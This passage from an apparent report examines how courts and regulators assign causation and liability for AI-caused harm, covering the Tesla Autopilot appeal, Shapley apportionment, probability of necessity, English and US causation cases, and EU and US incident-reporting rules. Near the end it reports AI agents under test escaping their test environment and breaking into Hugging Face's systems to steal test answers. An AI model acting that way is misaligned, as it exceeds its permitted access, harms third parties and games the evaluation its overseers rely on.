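Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

Much of the argument is about the $200 million in punitive damages. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation says the award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous product could deserve punishment even if a drunk driver was more to blame for a particular crash. The foundation's stronger argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

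The jury's percentages matter more to the size of the award. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The Chamber compares the $200 million in punitive damages with Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, which gives a ratio of nearly five to one. Compared with the plaintiffs' full $129 million, the ratio is about 1.6 to one, well within the limit. The Chamber's method lets the driver's fault reduce Tesla's punitive damages as well as the compensation it owes, whereas using the full amount treats Tesla as having caused the whole loss, as the but-for test does.

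### When bad luck would have caused the same harm

The problem is harder when a wrongful cause coincides with an innocent one and either alone would have caused the injury. The wrongdoer is still a factual cause under section 27 of the third Restatement, and Sebok discusses a draft of the section meant to settle how much the wrongdoer must pay. The draft's rules depend on whether the other cause was also wrongful and whether it came at the same time or later.

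| Timing | The other cause is also wrongful | The other cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Both wrongdoers are liable | The drafters take no position |
| The other cause comes later, but before trial | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole continuing loss | The first wrongdoer pays only for the loss up to the later event |

For example, if lightning and a careless software update together silence a hospital's patient monitors and a patient dies, the draft does not determine whether the developer owes the patient's family full damages, partial damages or none.

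The drafters thought two principles conflicted. A wrongdoer should repair all the natural consequences of the wrong, which is why each of two careless fire-starters can be liable for the whole house. But a wrongdoer should not have to pay for a loss that natural causes would have produced anyway, since that would leave the victim better off than if nobody had wronged her. Sebok says the drafters considered the principles evenly balanced and declined to choose between them.

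Sebok also doubts that the other rules fit together. In his example, a basketball player has five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year when a careless cyclist ends his career. A year later, just before the trial, a doctor's malpractice causes an injury that would have ended his career anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million. If a natural event had done the same damage as the doctor, the cyclist would owe only $1 million. Sebok cannot see why the cyclist should owe more because the second event was somebody's fault.

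England's highest court reached the same two results. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a careless driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot him in the same leg. The driver had to keep paying for the original disability. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), a man injured his back at work and later developed an unrelated spinal disease. His employer's liability for lost earnings stopped at the point when the disease would have ended his working life anyway.

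Sebok's objection has a reasonable answer. The doctor injured a man who had already lost his career, so the doctor can say that he took none of those earnings away. If the cyclist can also stop paying after a year, the player has lost $5 million through two people's carelessness and recovers only $1 million. Nobody would have compensated him for a natural disease, so ending the cyclist's liability when a disease strikes leaves no such gap.

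Sebok is also dissatisfied with the rule for natural events. He imagines a woman whom someone's negligence leaves infertile, and who a year later catches a disease that would have made her infertile anyway. The draft would compensate her for one year. He thinks it should compensate her for a lifetime of disappointment, though he concedes he may not have an airtight argument.

The unsettled rule could matter for AI systems because the other cause of an injury may be illness or bad weather, which are nobody's fault. But two causes rarely coincide exactly. A chatbot user's depression, for example, usually begins before the conversations, and in that case the rules on aggravation apply instead.

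### The Shapley value

Economists have a formula for dividing a joint loss, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the causes arriving one at a time, notes how much harm each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. If v(S) is the harm that a group of causes S would produce on its own, then a cause arriving after S adds:

v(S with the new cause) − v(S)

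On the hospital ward where any two of three failures are enough to harm the patient, the second failure to occur adds the whole harm, and the first and third add nothing. The AI system's missed alert comes second in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3. Short staffing and the faulty procedure also get 1/3 each.

Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to 1, so a judge could use them to divide the damages.

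*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) suggests the Shapley value as a benchmark for cases where one wrongdoer has compensated the victim in full and is claiming money back from the others.

The Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding model code written by a group of European scholars, reach a similar result without a formula. When several activities probably contributed to a harm but none caused all of it or any identifiable part, the Principles presume that each activity caused an equal share.

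The formula can also handle injuries that happen in stages. In a simplified version of the Cruise crash with invented figures, the Nissan's impact does $4 million of harm and the dragging adds $2 million. If the Nissan comes first in the calculation, it adds $4 million and the robotaxi's faulty software adds $2 million. If the software comes first, it adds nothing, because nobody is under the car, and the Nissan then adds all $6 million. Averaging the two orders assigns $5 million to the Nissan's driver and $1 million to Cruise.

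The Nissan's driver alone pays for the first impact, and the driver and Cruise split the cost of the dragging equally. That split is hard to defend if Cruise was much more to blame for the dragging. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, deal with this by giving each wrongdoer a weight. If Cruise bore three-quarters of the fault for the dragging, it would pay $1.5 million and the driver $4.5 million. Ferey and Dehez show that this weighted version corresponds to the Restatement's method of dividing damages by causation and then by responsibility.

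*How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) defines an acceptable judgment as one to which no group of wrongdoers can object. Here, Cruise could object to paying more than $2 million, since that is all the harm it added. Any split of the $2 million between Cruise and the driver would be acceptable, so causation sets the limits on each party's share and fault determines the amount within those limits.

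### Why courts weigh fault as well

Without weights, the formula measures only how much difference a cause makes, averaged over combinations of causes, most of which never occurred. When two causes were both necessary for an indivisible harm, each gets half. Tesla and McGee would therefore have split the $129 million equally whether McGee had glanced away for a second or had fallen asleep drunk.

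The formula also gives shares to causes that nobody can sue. In the example of the overloaded emergency line, the public made 700 of the 1,103 calls, and burglar alarms and an AI assistant made the rest. If we count the calls individually, the public's share is 63%, although people with emergencies did nothing wrong. Somebody still has to decide whether the victims bear that 63% of the loss or the owners of the alarms and the assistant pay it.

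The formula would assign half to the lightning and half to the software update. Neither of the drafters' principles supports charging the developer half the damages, although that might seem a sensible compromise. The developer would owe all the damages under one principle and none under the other.

A court that wanted to use the formula would need to know how much harm each combination of causes would have done. In *Benavides*, that includes what McGee would have done in a car without Autopilot, which the two sides dispute. Fault percentages require less information, and they give companies a reason to take care, because a more careless company can expect a larger share. But jurors have no agreed method for choosing the percentages. A judge can check the arithmetic behind a Shapley value, but nobody can show that Tesla's share should have been 33% rather than 25%, a difference of about $10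 million in compensation alone.

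## Proving the AI's part when the evidence runs out

A court divides damages only among parties whose conduct contributed to the harm, and no patient in the hospital example can prove that the AI triage tool contributed to hers. The tool raised the number of missed patients from 10 to 16 in every 100, but none of the 16 can show that she is one of the additional 6.

Her chance of being one of them is the excess share, meaning the extra misses divided by all the misses:

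(16 − 10) / 16 = 37.5%

That is less than half, so all 16 lose. If misses had risen to 22, the excess share would be 12/22, or 54.5%, and all 22 patients might win, including the 10 whom the old procedure would also have missed.

The excess share passes 50% when the tool more than doubles the number of misses, and some courts have made doubling a requirement. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a federal court in California that in 2004 required women suing over silicone breast implants to show that the implants had doubled their risk of disease. Other courts have resisted this requirement. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists a 1999 appeals decision on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that rejected the trial court's "doubling dose" analysis.

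### Why the all-or-nothing result troubles courts

The compensation bears little relation to the harm. A developer whose tool injures 6 patients in every 100 pays nothing, while one whose tool injures 12 pays for 22. At 20 misses the excess share is exactly half, so every claim fails, but one more injury in every 100 patients raises the bill from nothing to 21 full awards. A developer that expects to stay below this threshold has little financial reason to prevent the injuries its tool causes.

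Judges also hesitate to decide a person's case from figures about a group. Goldberg (2014) discusses this as a difference between a statistical chance and a personal one. The 37.5% applies equally to a patient whose pulse doubled in front of the nurses and one whose only symptom was tiredness, although the old procedure would have been much more likely to catch the first case.

A good defence of the usual rule is that it keeps the number of wrong verdicts low. The court is wrong in 6 cases if it rejects all 16 claims, and in 10 if it accepts them all.

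### Why 37.5% may be too low

The calculation assumes that the tool never caught a patient whom the old procedure would have missed. Suppose it caught 4 such patients in every 100. Then only 6 of the old procedure's 10 misses are still among the tool's 16, so the tool harmed the other 10. Each patient's chance rises to 10/16, or 62.5%, and all 16 could win. If the tool rescued r patients in every 100, the chance is:

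(6 + r) / 16

Three rescues are enough to raise it above half. This is awkward for the developer, because every patient it can prove the tool saved strengthens the claims of the patients the tool missed.

Some rescues are likely, because a nurse may overlook a patient at the end of a long shift and software does not get tired. If the two systems' misses were independent, the old procedure would have caught 90% of the patients the tool missed, the same share it caught overall, and each claimant's chance would be 90%. The real figure is probably lower, since some patients are hard for either system to spot.

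The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the quantity we are looking for the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both in fact occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out the lowest and highest values that a set of figures allows. Let a be the share of patients missed with the tool and b the share missed with the old procedure. When a is larger than b, the limits are:

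lowest = (a − b) / a

highest = the smaller of a and (1 − b), divided by a

When a is 0.16 and b is 0.10, the excess share of 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%, is only the minimum. The maximum is 0.16/0.16, or 100%. If misses had risen to 22 per 100, the range would be 54.5% to 100%.

Tian and Pearl conclude that requiring the risk to double is a conservative reading of "more probable than not". The chance of causation must be above half if the risk has more than doubled, but it may also be above half if the risk has increased by less. A patient who has to prove her case can't rely on that possibility, because a range from 37.5% to 100% does not show whether the chance is above half.

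### Comparing like with like

These limits depend on the assumption that the patients triaged by the tool were like those triaged under the old procedure. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption confounding.

Suppose half the wards use the tool, and those wards tend to receive easier patients. The records still show 16 misses per 100 with the tool and 10 without it, but a randomised trial shows that the old procedure would miss 8.5 per 100 if every ward used it. Since the old procedure misses 10 per 100 on the wards that use it now, it would miss 7 per 100 on the tool's wards. The tool therefore added at least 9 misses per 100 there, not the 6 suggested by the records, so the chance that it caused a given patient's miss is at least 9/16, or 56%. If the tool's wards had received harder patients, the correction would have lowered this chance instead.

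Tian and Pearl prove that trials and ordinary records together can set tighter limits on the probability that an AI tool caused a harm than either can separately. A simple estimate of this probability is the excess share, the fraction of harms among people exposed to the tool beyond those expected without it. They show that this estimate is exactly right if the groups with and without the tool are comparable and the tool never prevented a harm that would otherwise have happened.

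### Harm that comes earlier

Even the probability of necessity can miss some of the harm if it treats the outcome as yes or no. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a hypothetical group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. The excess share is 6/24, or 25%.

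The radiation may have given leukaemia to 6 men and done nothing to the other 18. Or it may have brought everyone's leukaemia forward by five years, and so contributed to all 24 cases, even though 18 of the men would still have fallen ill within the 20 years without the radiation. Both possibilities produce the same totals, so we cannot tell from the totals which is true. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes confusing a share like this 6 in 24 with the probability of causation as a common fallacy.

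The triage figures could hide the same thing. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as missed if nobody raises the alarm within two hours. The old procedure might have missed a particular patient for three hours, and the tool missed her for nine. She would count as missed in both totals, so the excess share is calculated as if the tool had not affected her, even though she may have lost a kidney because of the extra six hours.

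The opposite mistake is also possible. Greenland and Robins point out that counting every case to which an exposure contributed leaves out how much time each person lost. If the tool delayed treatment for all 16 patients, it may have harmed them all, but a ten-minute delay does far less harm than a nine-hour one. A court would still have to value the additional harm to each patient, as it does in any aggravation claim.

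### Fairchild and increased risk

English law makes a well-known exception for claimants who cannot prove causation in the usual way. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could show whose asbestos had started a particular man's cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

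The increase can be small. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court held an employer liable even though a woman's slight exposure to asbestos at work had raised her risk by only 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere. Her excess share was about 15%, less than half that of our hospital patients.

If *Fairchild* applied to the hospital, all 16 patients would win, and the defendant would pay 16 full awards even though the tool caused only 6 of the injuries. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords tried to limit such liability by making each employer pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma, but the Court of Appeal applied the proportionate rule to lung cancer in 2016. Under that rule, each of the 16 patients would receive 37.5% of her loss, and the defendant would pay the equivalent of 6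 full awards, matching the number of injuries the tool caused.

An English court would probably not extend *Fairchild* this far. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords held that adding one possible cause to four others did not prove causation. The hospital case also differs from *Fairchild*, where nobody knew how the cancer had started. Here we know that late treatment harmed the patient after the tool failed to flag her. We don't know what the nurses would have done without the tool, but courts routinely decide that kind of question on the balance of probabilities.

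### Loss of a chance

The patient could also claim that her injury was the lost chance of timely treatment. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor first made the mistake, and valued his death at $875,000. His family received 37.5% of that amount, $328,125, for the lost chance. The state's highest court approved this method for medical malpractice.

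By coincidence, each of our patients can prove the same chance. Each would receive 37.5% of her loss, and the hospital would again pay the equivalent of 6 full awards in total. A claim against the developer would be less certain because the court limited its decision to malpractice.

English courts have rejected this approach for medical injuries. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a boy injured his hip falling from a rope, and a hospital took five days to diagnose it properly. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages for the disability, but the House of Lords awarded him nothing for it, because the fall had probably made it unavoidable before he reached the hospital. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the Lords refused, by three votes to two, to compensate a man for the reduction in his chance of survival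 from 42% to 25% after a late cancer diagnosis.

Paying for chances gets the total compensation right but every individual award wrong. Ten of the patients receive 37.5% of a loss the tool did not cause, and the other six receive the same share of a loss that should have been compensated in full. If a full award is £100,000 per patient, the overpayments and underpayments total £750,000. Under the usual rule, the error would be £600,000, all of it owed to the six, who would wrongly receive nothing.

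A lopsided version of the rule is harder to defend. Suppose courts award damages in proportion to the chance that the defendant caused the injury when that chance is below half, but award full damages when it is above half. The defendant then pays for 6 injuries when it caused 6 and for 22 when it caused 12, so it sometimes pays too much and never too little.

### Market-share liability

The women in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years the women could not identify the maker of their mothers' pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each company paying in proportion to its share.

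This does not help the 16 patients, who know which tool the hospital used but cannot show whether it made a difference. The rule would suit a patient who can prove that a faulty tool harmed her but not which company supplied it. If three companies with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20% had sold tools with the same fault, they could pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 of a $1 million award. Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

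That works only if the products are equally dangerous. DES pills were nearly identical, whereas two triage tools trained on different records may fail on different patients. The argument is stronger if several companies built their tools on the same faulty model, but then the patient may prefer to sue the model's developer.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Courts sometimes make the defendant disprove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired at the same time, and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Each had to pay unless he could prove the pellet was not his.

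*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is closer to a case about an AI system. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that a lifeguard would have made no difference. It reasoned in part that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel's carelessness had deprived the family of evidence. A company that carelessly fails to keep records of what its AI system did puts an injured person in much the same position.

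Yet if both sides accept the 37.5% figure, shifting the burden doesn't change the outcome. The hospital then has to show that the old procedure would probably have missed the patient too, and it can, because the chance of that is 62.5%.

But if nobody knows how many patients the tool rescued, the chance that it harmed her lies between 37.5% and 100%. Whichever side has the burden of proof then loses, because she cannot prove that the chance is above half, and the hospital can prove that it is below half only by showing that the tool rescued at most one patient in every 100.

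The table shows how many full awards the defendant would pay under each rule, assuming no rescues.

| Rule | 16 misses, 6 of them due to the tool | 22 misses, 12 of them due to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | 0 | 22 |
| *Fairchild* with full damages | 16 | 22 |
| Damages in proportion to the chance | 6 | 12 |
| Proportionate damages below half, full damages above | 6 | 22 |
| Burden of proof on the defendant | 0 | 22 |

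### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with uncertain causation by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume some of what claimants cannot prove. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones.

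Compensable damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could matter to chatbot users. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a triage tool, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form. A patient might use this article to obtain the developer's test results, earlier complaints about missed patients and the scores the tool gave her.

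Under Article 10, she still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions can help her:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if there was an obvious malfunction.
- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
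- The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The explanatory recitals, published by the Council of the EU, list machine learning as an example of technical complexity. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or how that makes her case harder to prove.

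### The presumptions in the hospital

A product claim compares the tool with a safe version of it. Suppose the safe version would miss 10 patients in every 100, as the old procedure did. Late treatment is the kind of harm a faulty triage tool typically causes, so once a patient proves the defect, the court presumes it caused her injury.

The developer would reply that a safe version would probably have missed her too, since the excess share is only 37.5%. But that share is a minimum, so the developer would also need to show that the faulty version rescued almost nobody whom the safe one would have missed. The developer is much better placed than the patient to test this, because it can run both versions on the same records. Article 10 sets no standard for how strong this reply must be, and national courts may differ.

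The effect of the presumption for difficult cases depends on how courts read the word "likely". According to the recitals, national law often requires a high degree of probability. German judges, for example, must normally be practically certain. A patient with a 54.5% chance, who might win in an English court, might therefore lose in Germany under the usual standard, and the presumption could help that patient win there. It may not help someone with a 37.5% chance unless courts read "likely" to mean less than "more likely than not".

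### Harm partly caused by other people

Article 13 does not let a company pay the victim less because a third party also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer of a defective monitoring system therefore owes a dead patient's family full compensation even if a nurse's negligence was another cause of the death. The manufacturer may then claim money from the nurse's employer if national law allows.

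The recitals apply this to software flaws. A manufacturer whose product was unsafe because of a security hole stays fully liable even if a criminal exploited it, which removes much of the dispute over intervening acts. The manufacturer may pay less, or nothing, if the injured person was at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

The rule applies only once the claimant has proved, or the court has presumed, that the defect was a cause. It also covers only other people's acts. An existing illness is neither a third party's act nor the patient's fault, so national rules on aggravation will presumably still determine how much it reduces the damages.

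### Which countries are ready?

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 had draft laws, 7 had taken first steps, and 5, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled the final vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the law passed and takes effect on 9 December. The Netherlands and Slovakia also had bills before parliament in the summer and were aiming for the autumn.

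If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a patient there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. The patient would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new national laws may also differ. Member states generally cannot be stricter or more lenient than the directive, but Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That could make the presumption easier to use in those countries until a court decides whether the wording is allowed.

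### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive mainly covers companies that make or supply products, so a hospital that only uses an AI tool falls outside it, even if it carelessly switched to the tool without a trial. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered such a hospital. In some circumstances, courts could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had led to an AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output, or the lack of one, caused her injury.

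The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, officially because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also describes the withdrawal as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The European Parliament was still debating the withdrawal in October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and an injured patient still needs liability law to get compensation.

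Liability for harm during testing may be a more serious gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before a system's commercial release. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers testing and development.

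### What a log can show

Group figures matter most when nobody has good evidence about the individual. Suppose the old procedure required nurses to raise the alarm at a pulse of 120, and the tool's log shows that it recorded one patient's pulse at 128 and ranked her last. She then has evidence from her own case that the old procedure would have required an alarm.

That still does not prove that a nurse would have followed the rule. Suppose that 3 of the old procedure's 10 misses happened because the rule did not cover the patient's symptoms, and the other 7 because a busy nurse did not apply it. The rule did cover the patient with the pulse of 128. If the nurses' lapses were unrelated to the tool's misses, the chance that a nurse would have caught her is 93%, because nurses caught 90 of the 97 patients who met the rule. But if the tool missed all 10 of the patients whom the old procedure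 would have missed, then 13 of the 16 patients the tool missed met the rule, and a nurse would have caught only 6 of those 13, or 46%. We cannot tell from the log which assumption is correct.

Before switching, the hospital could have run the tool in the background for a few months and counted the patients whom each system caught and the other missed. If a patient alleges that the hospital was careless to switch without such a trial, the evidence is missing because of the carelessness she alleges, as it was in the motel case.

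Poor records can also make it uncertain whether the AI was involved at all. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) corrects for this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the person was exposed, given that she suffered the harm. For example, the tool used in the case of the patient with a 54.5% probability of causation might have been offline at times and handled only 80% of the missed patients. If no log shows whether it handled her, her probability falls to about 44%, which is too low for her to win.

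The new directive gives companies a reason to keep such records. According to the recitals, a product without legally required logging counts as breaking safety rules, so the court presumes that it was defective. The court does not automatically presume that the defect caused the injury; that is a separate presumption. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but Stanciuc reports that recent amendments have delayed a core part of the Act.

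### Rerunning the system

With ordinary software, an expert can repair the fault, rerun the patient's data and see whether the alert appears. This is some of the best evidence available, because it tests what the corrected system would have done for that patient.

The expert needs the exact version that the hospital used, with the same settings and data, but companies update AI systems often. Some systems also give different answers to the same input, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the corrected version raises the alert in 700 of 1,000 runs and nurses act on 75% of alerts. The chance that the patient would have received help is then 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5%, and she narrowly wins. With 650 alerts, the chance is 48.8%, and she loses. The expert's choice of settings could account for a difference of that size.

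It is also not always clear what the corrected version is. A programmer can fix a wrong number in a dosing formula, but a developer who finds that a machine-learning model overlooks sepsis in young women may have to retrain it. The new model will also behave differently in other ways, and retraining it twice may produce two models that disagree about the same patient. The court would then need to see results from several plausible repairs and should be suspicious of a party that presents only one.

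The AI's part is even harder to prove in a long conversation. An expert can replace one harmful reply from a chatbot with what a safer model would have written, but the log does not show how the user would have answered the safer reply. The expert can simulate the user's answers with another language model, but that model would have little information about him, so a jury should give the simulated answers very little weight.

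### What a causal model adds

A structural causal model, like the equations for the ward with three failures, includes the people around the system in the rerun. For the triage tool, one equation would calculate the alert from the patient's data, another would calculate the nurse's response from the alert, and a third would calculate the patient's injury from the time of treatment.

An expert can get the first equation by running the software. Medical research may give a rough version of the third. The second is usually the weakest, since it has to describe what a particular nurse would have done on a particular night. An expert could estimate it from how often the ward's nurses acted on other alerts, though a nurse who received hundreds of false alarms that week may have behaved quite differently.

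A model can match the hospital's records and still be wrong. Suppose the records show 10 misses per 100 patients before the tool was introduced and 16 after. Those figures fit a model in which the tool rescued nobody and another in which it rescued ten patients in every 100. But the chance that the tool harmed a given patient missed after its introduction is 37.5% in the first model and 100% in the second. Both calculations are equally precise, so a judge should ask the expert what evidence supports the number of rescues before relying on either answer.

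## How incident reporting rules treat partial causes

Incident reporting rules cannot require the same proof of harm that a court does. A court can spend years working out how many patients an AI triage tool harmed, but the tool's developer may have only 15 days to decide whether to report an injury to a regulator. Each rule has a trigger, the facts that oblige someone to file a report, and triggers differ widely in how strong the link between the AI system and the harm must be.

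### The words that link an AI system to a harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems "directly or indirectly ..." harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes the definition in full. The OECD definition creates no duty to report incidents, but it closely resembles the legal definition in the EU's AI Act.

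Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not define "incident", but the Commission's draft describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance. The OECD definition also covers harm from the ordinary use of a system. If an AI system works exactly as designed but makes an unsafe ward worse, that could count as an incident under the OECD definition but not under the Act.

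The AI Act imposes a separate reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A company that has signed the code must report a serious harm if its model's involvement "(directly or indirectly) led to" the harm, or if it suspects such a causal relationship "with reasonable likelihood".

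California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

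The California law addresses partial causes by excluding two things. The first is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The second is risk from information that was already publicly available in a similar form. This second exclusion makes the definition depend on what people could have found without the model. OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it argues that the Florida gunman could have found ChatGPT's answers elsewhere.

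New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer in New York has 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The RAISE Act's text, published by the New York State Senate, lets the developer amend its report later.

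### One break-in under two sets of rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents built on two of its models. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their closed test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. The agents' actions combined with existing weaknesses, because the software already had the flaw and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

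Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is hard to tell whether the agents deceived anyone without more information about what they did, which a report is meant to provide.

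The EU code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable within five days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

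### How the Commission reads "indirectly"

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers, who are usually the developers, to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. The Commission's draft guidance applies a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The word "indirectly" in the Act's definition of a serious incident allows for other steps between the malfunction and the harm, such as a doctor's decision, but does not relax the test.

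The draft's examples all follow this pattern. A doctor relies on a faulty analysis of a scan and gives the wrong treatment, a lender refuses a loan because of a mistaken credit score, and an employer never sees good candidates because software rejected them for their gender or ethnicity. In the example closest to the triage tool, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor overlooks a condition that "otherwise would have been easily identified". The triage case is harder because the hospital's old procedure would have missed 10 of the 16 patients anyway, and the draft has no example in which something else was already going wrong.

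The draft also does not make clear how certain a provider must be. It treats "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as the same standard for judging that the harm would not have occurred without the malfunction. A 37.5% chance that the tool harmed a particular patient might be reasonably likely, but it is not more probable than not.

Another passage excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. That could leave out many cases in which an AI system amplifies a human mistake. The first time a nurse misreads the tool's confusing screen, the error may well be unexpected. If it goes unreported, the regulator can't notice when nurses in five other hospitals make the same mistake.

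The draft's definition of a malfunction gives providers some control over what they have to report, because it includes failing to reach the performance stated in the provider's own technical documents. If those documents state that the tool misses up to 16 patients in every 100, missing 16 is not a malfunction by this measure. A regulator could still insist on a report, because the draft lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents, but a provider that promised lower performance would have an argument for not reporting.

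*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system, one event and one cause. It cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes. The but-for test makes this problem worse when, for example, two trading systems malfunction at once and each sells enough shares to crash a market by itself. Neither malfunction is a but-for cause, because the other would have crashed the market anyway, so on a literal reading neither provider has to report. The OECD definition handles this case better because it covers harm from "one or more AI systems", so the two malfunctions can be considered together.

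### When the clock starts

The European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces the current law, which requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The provider must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

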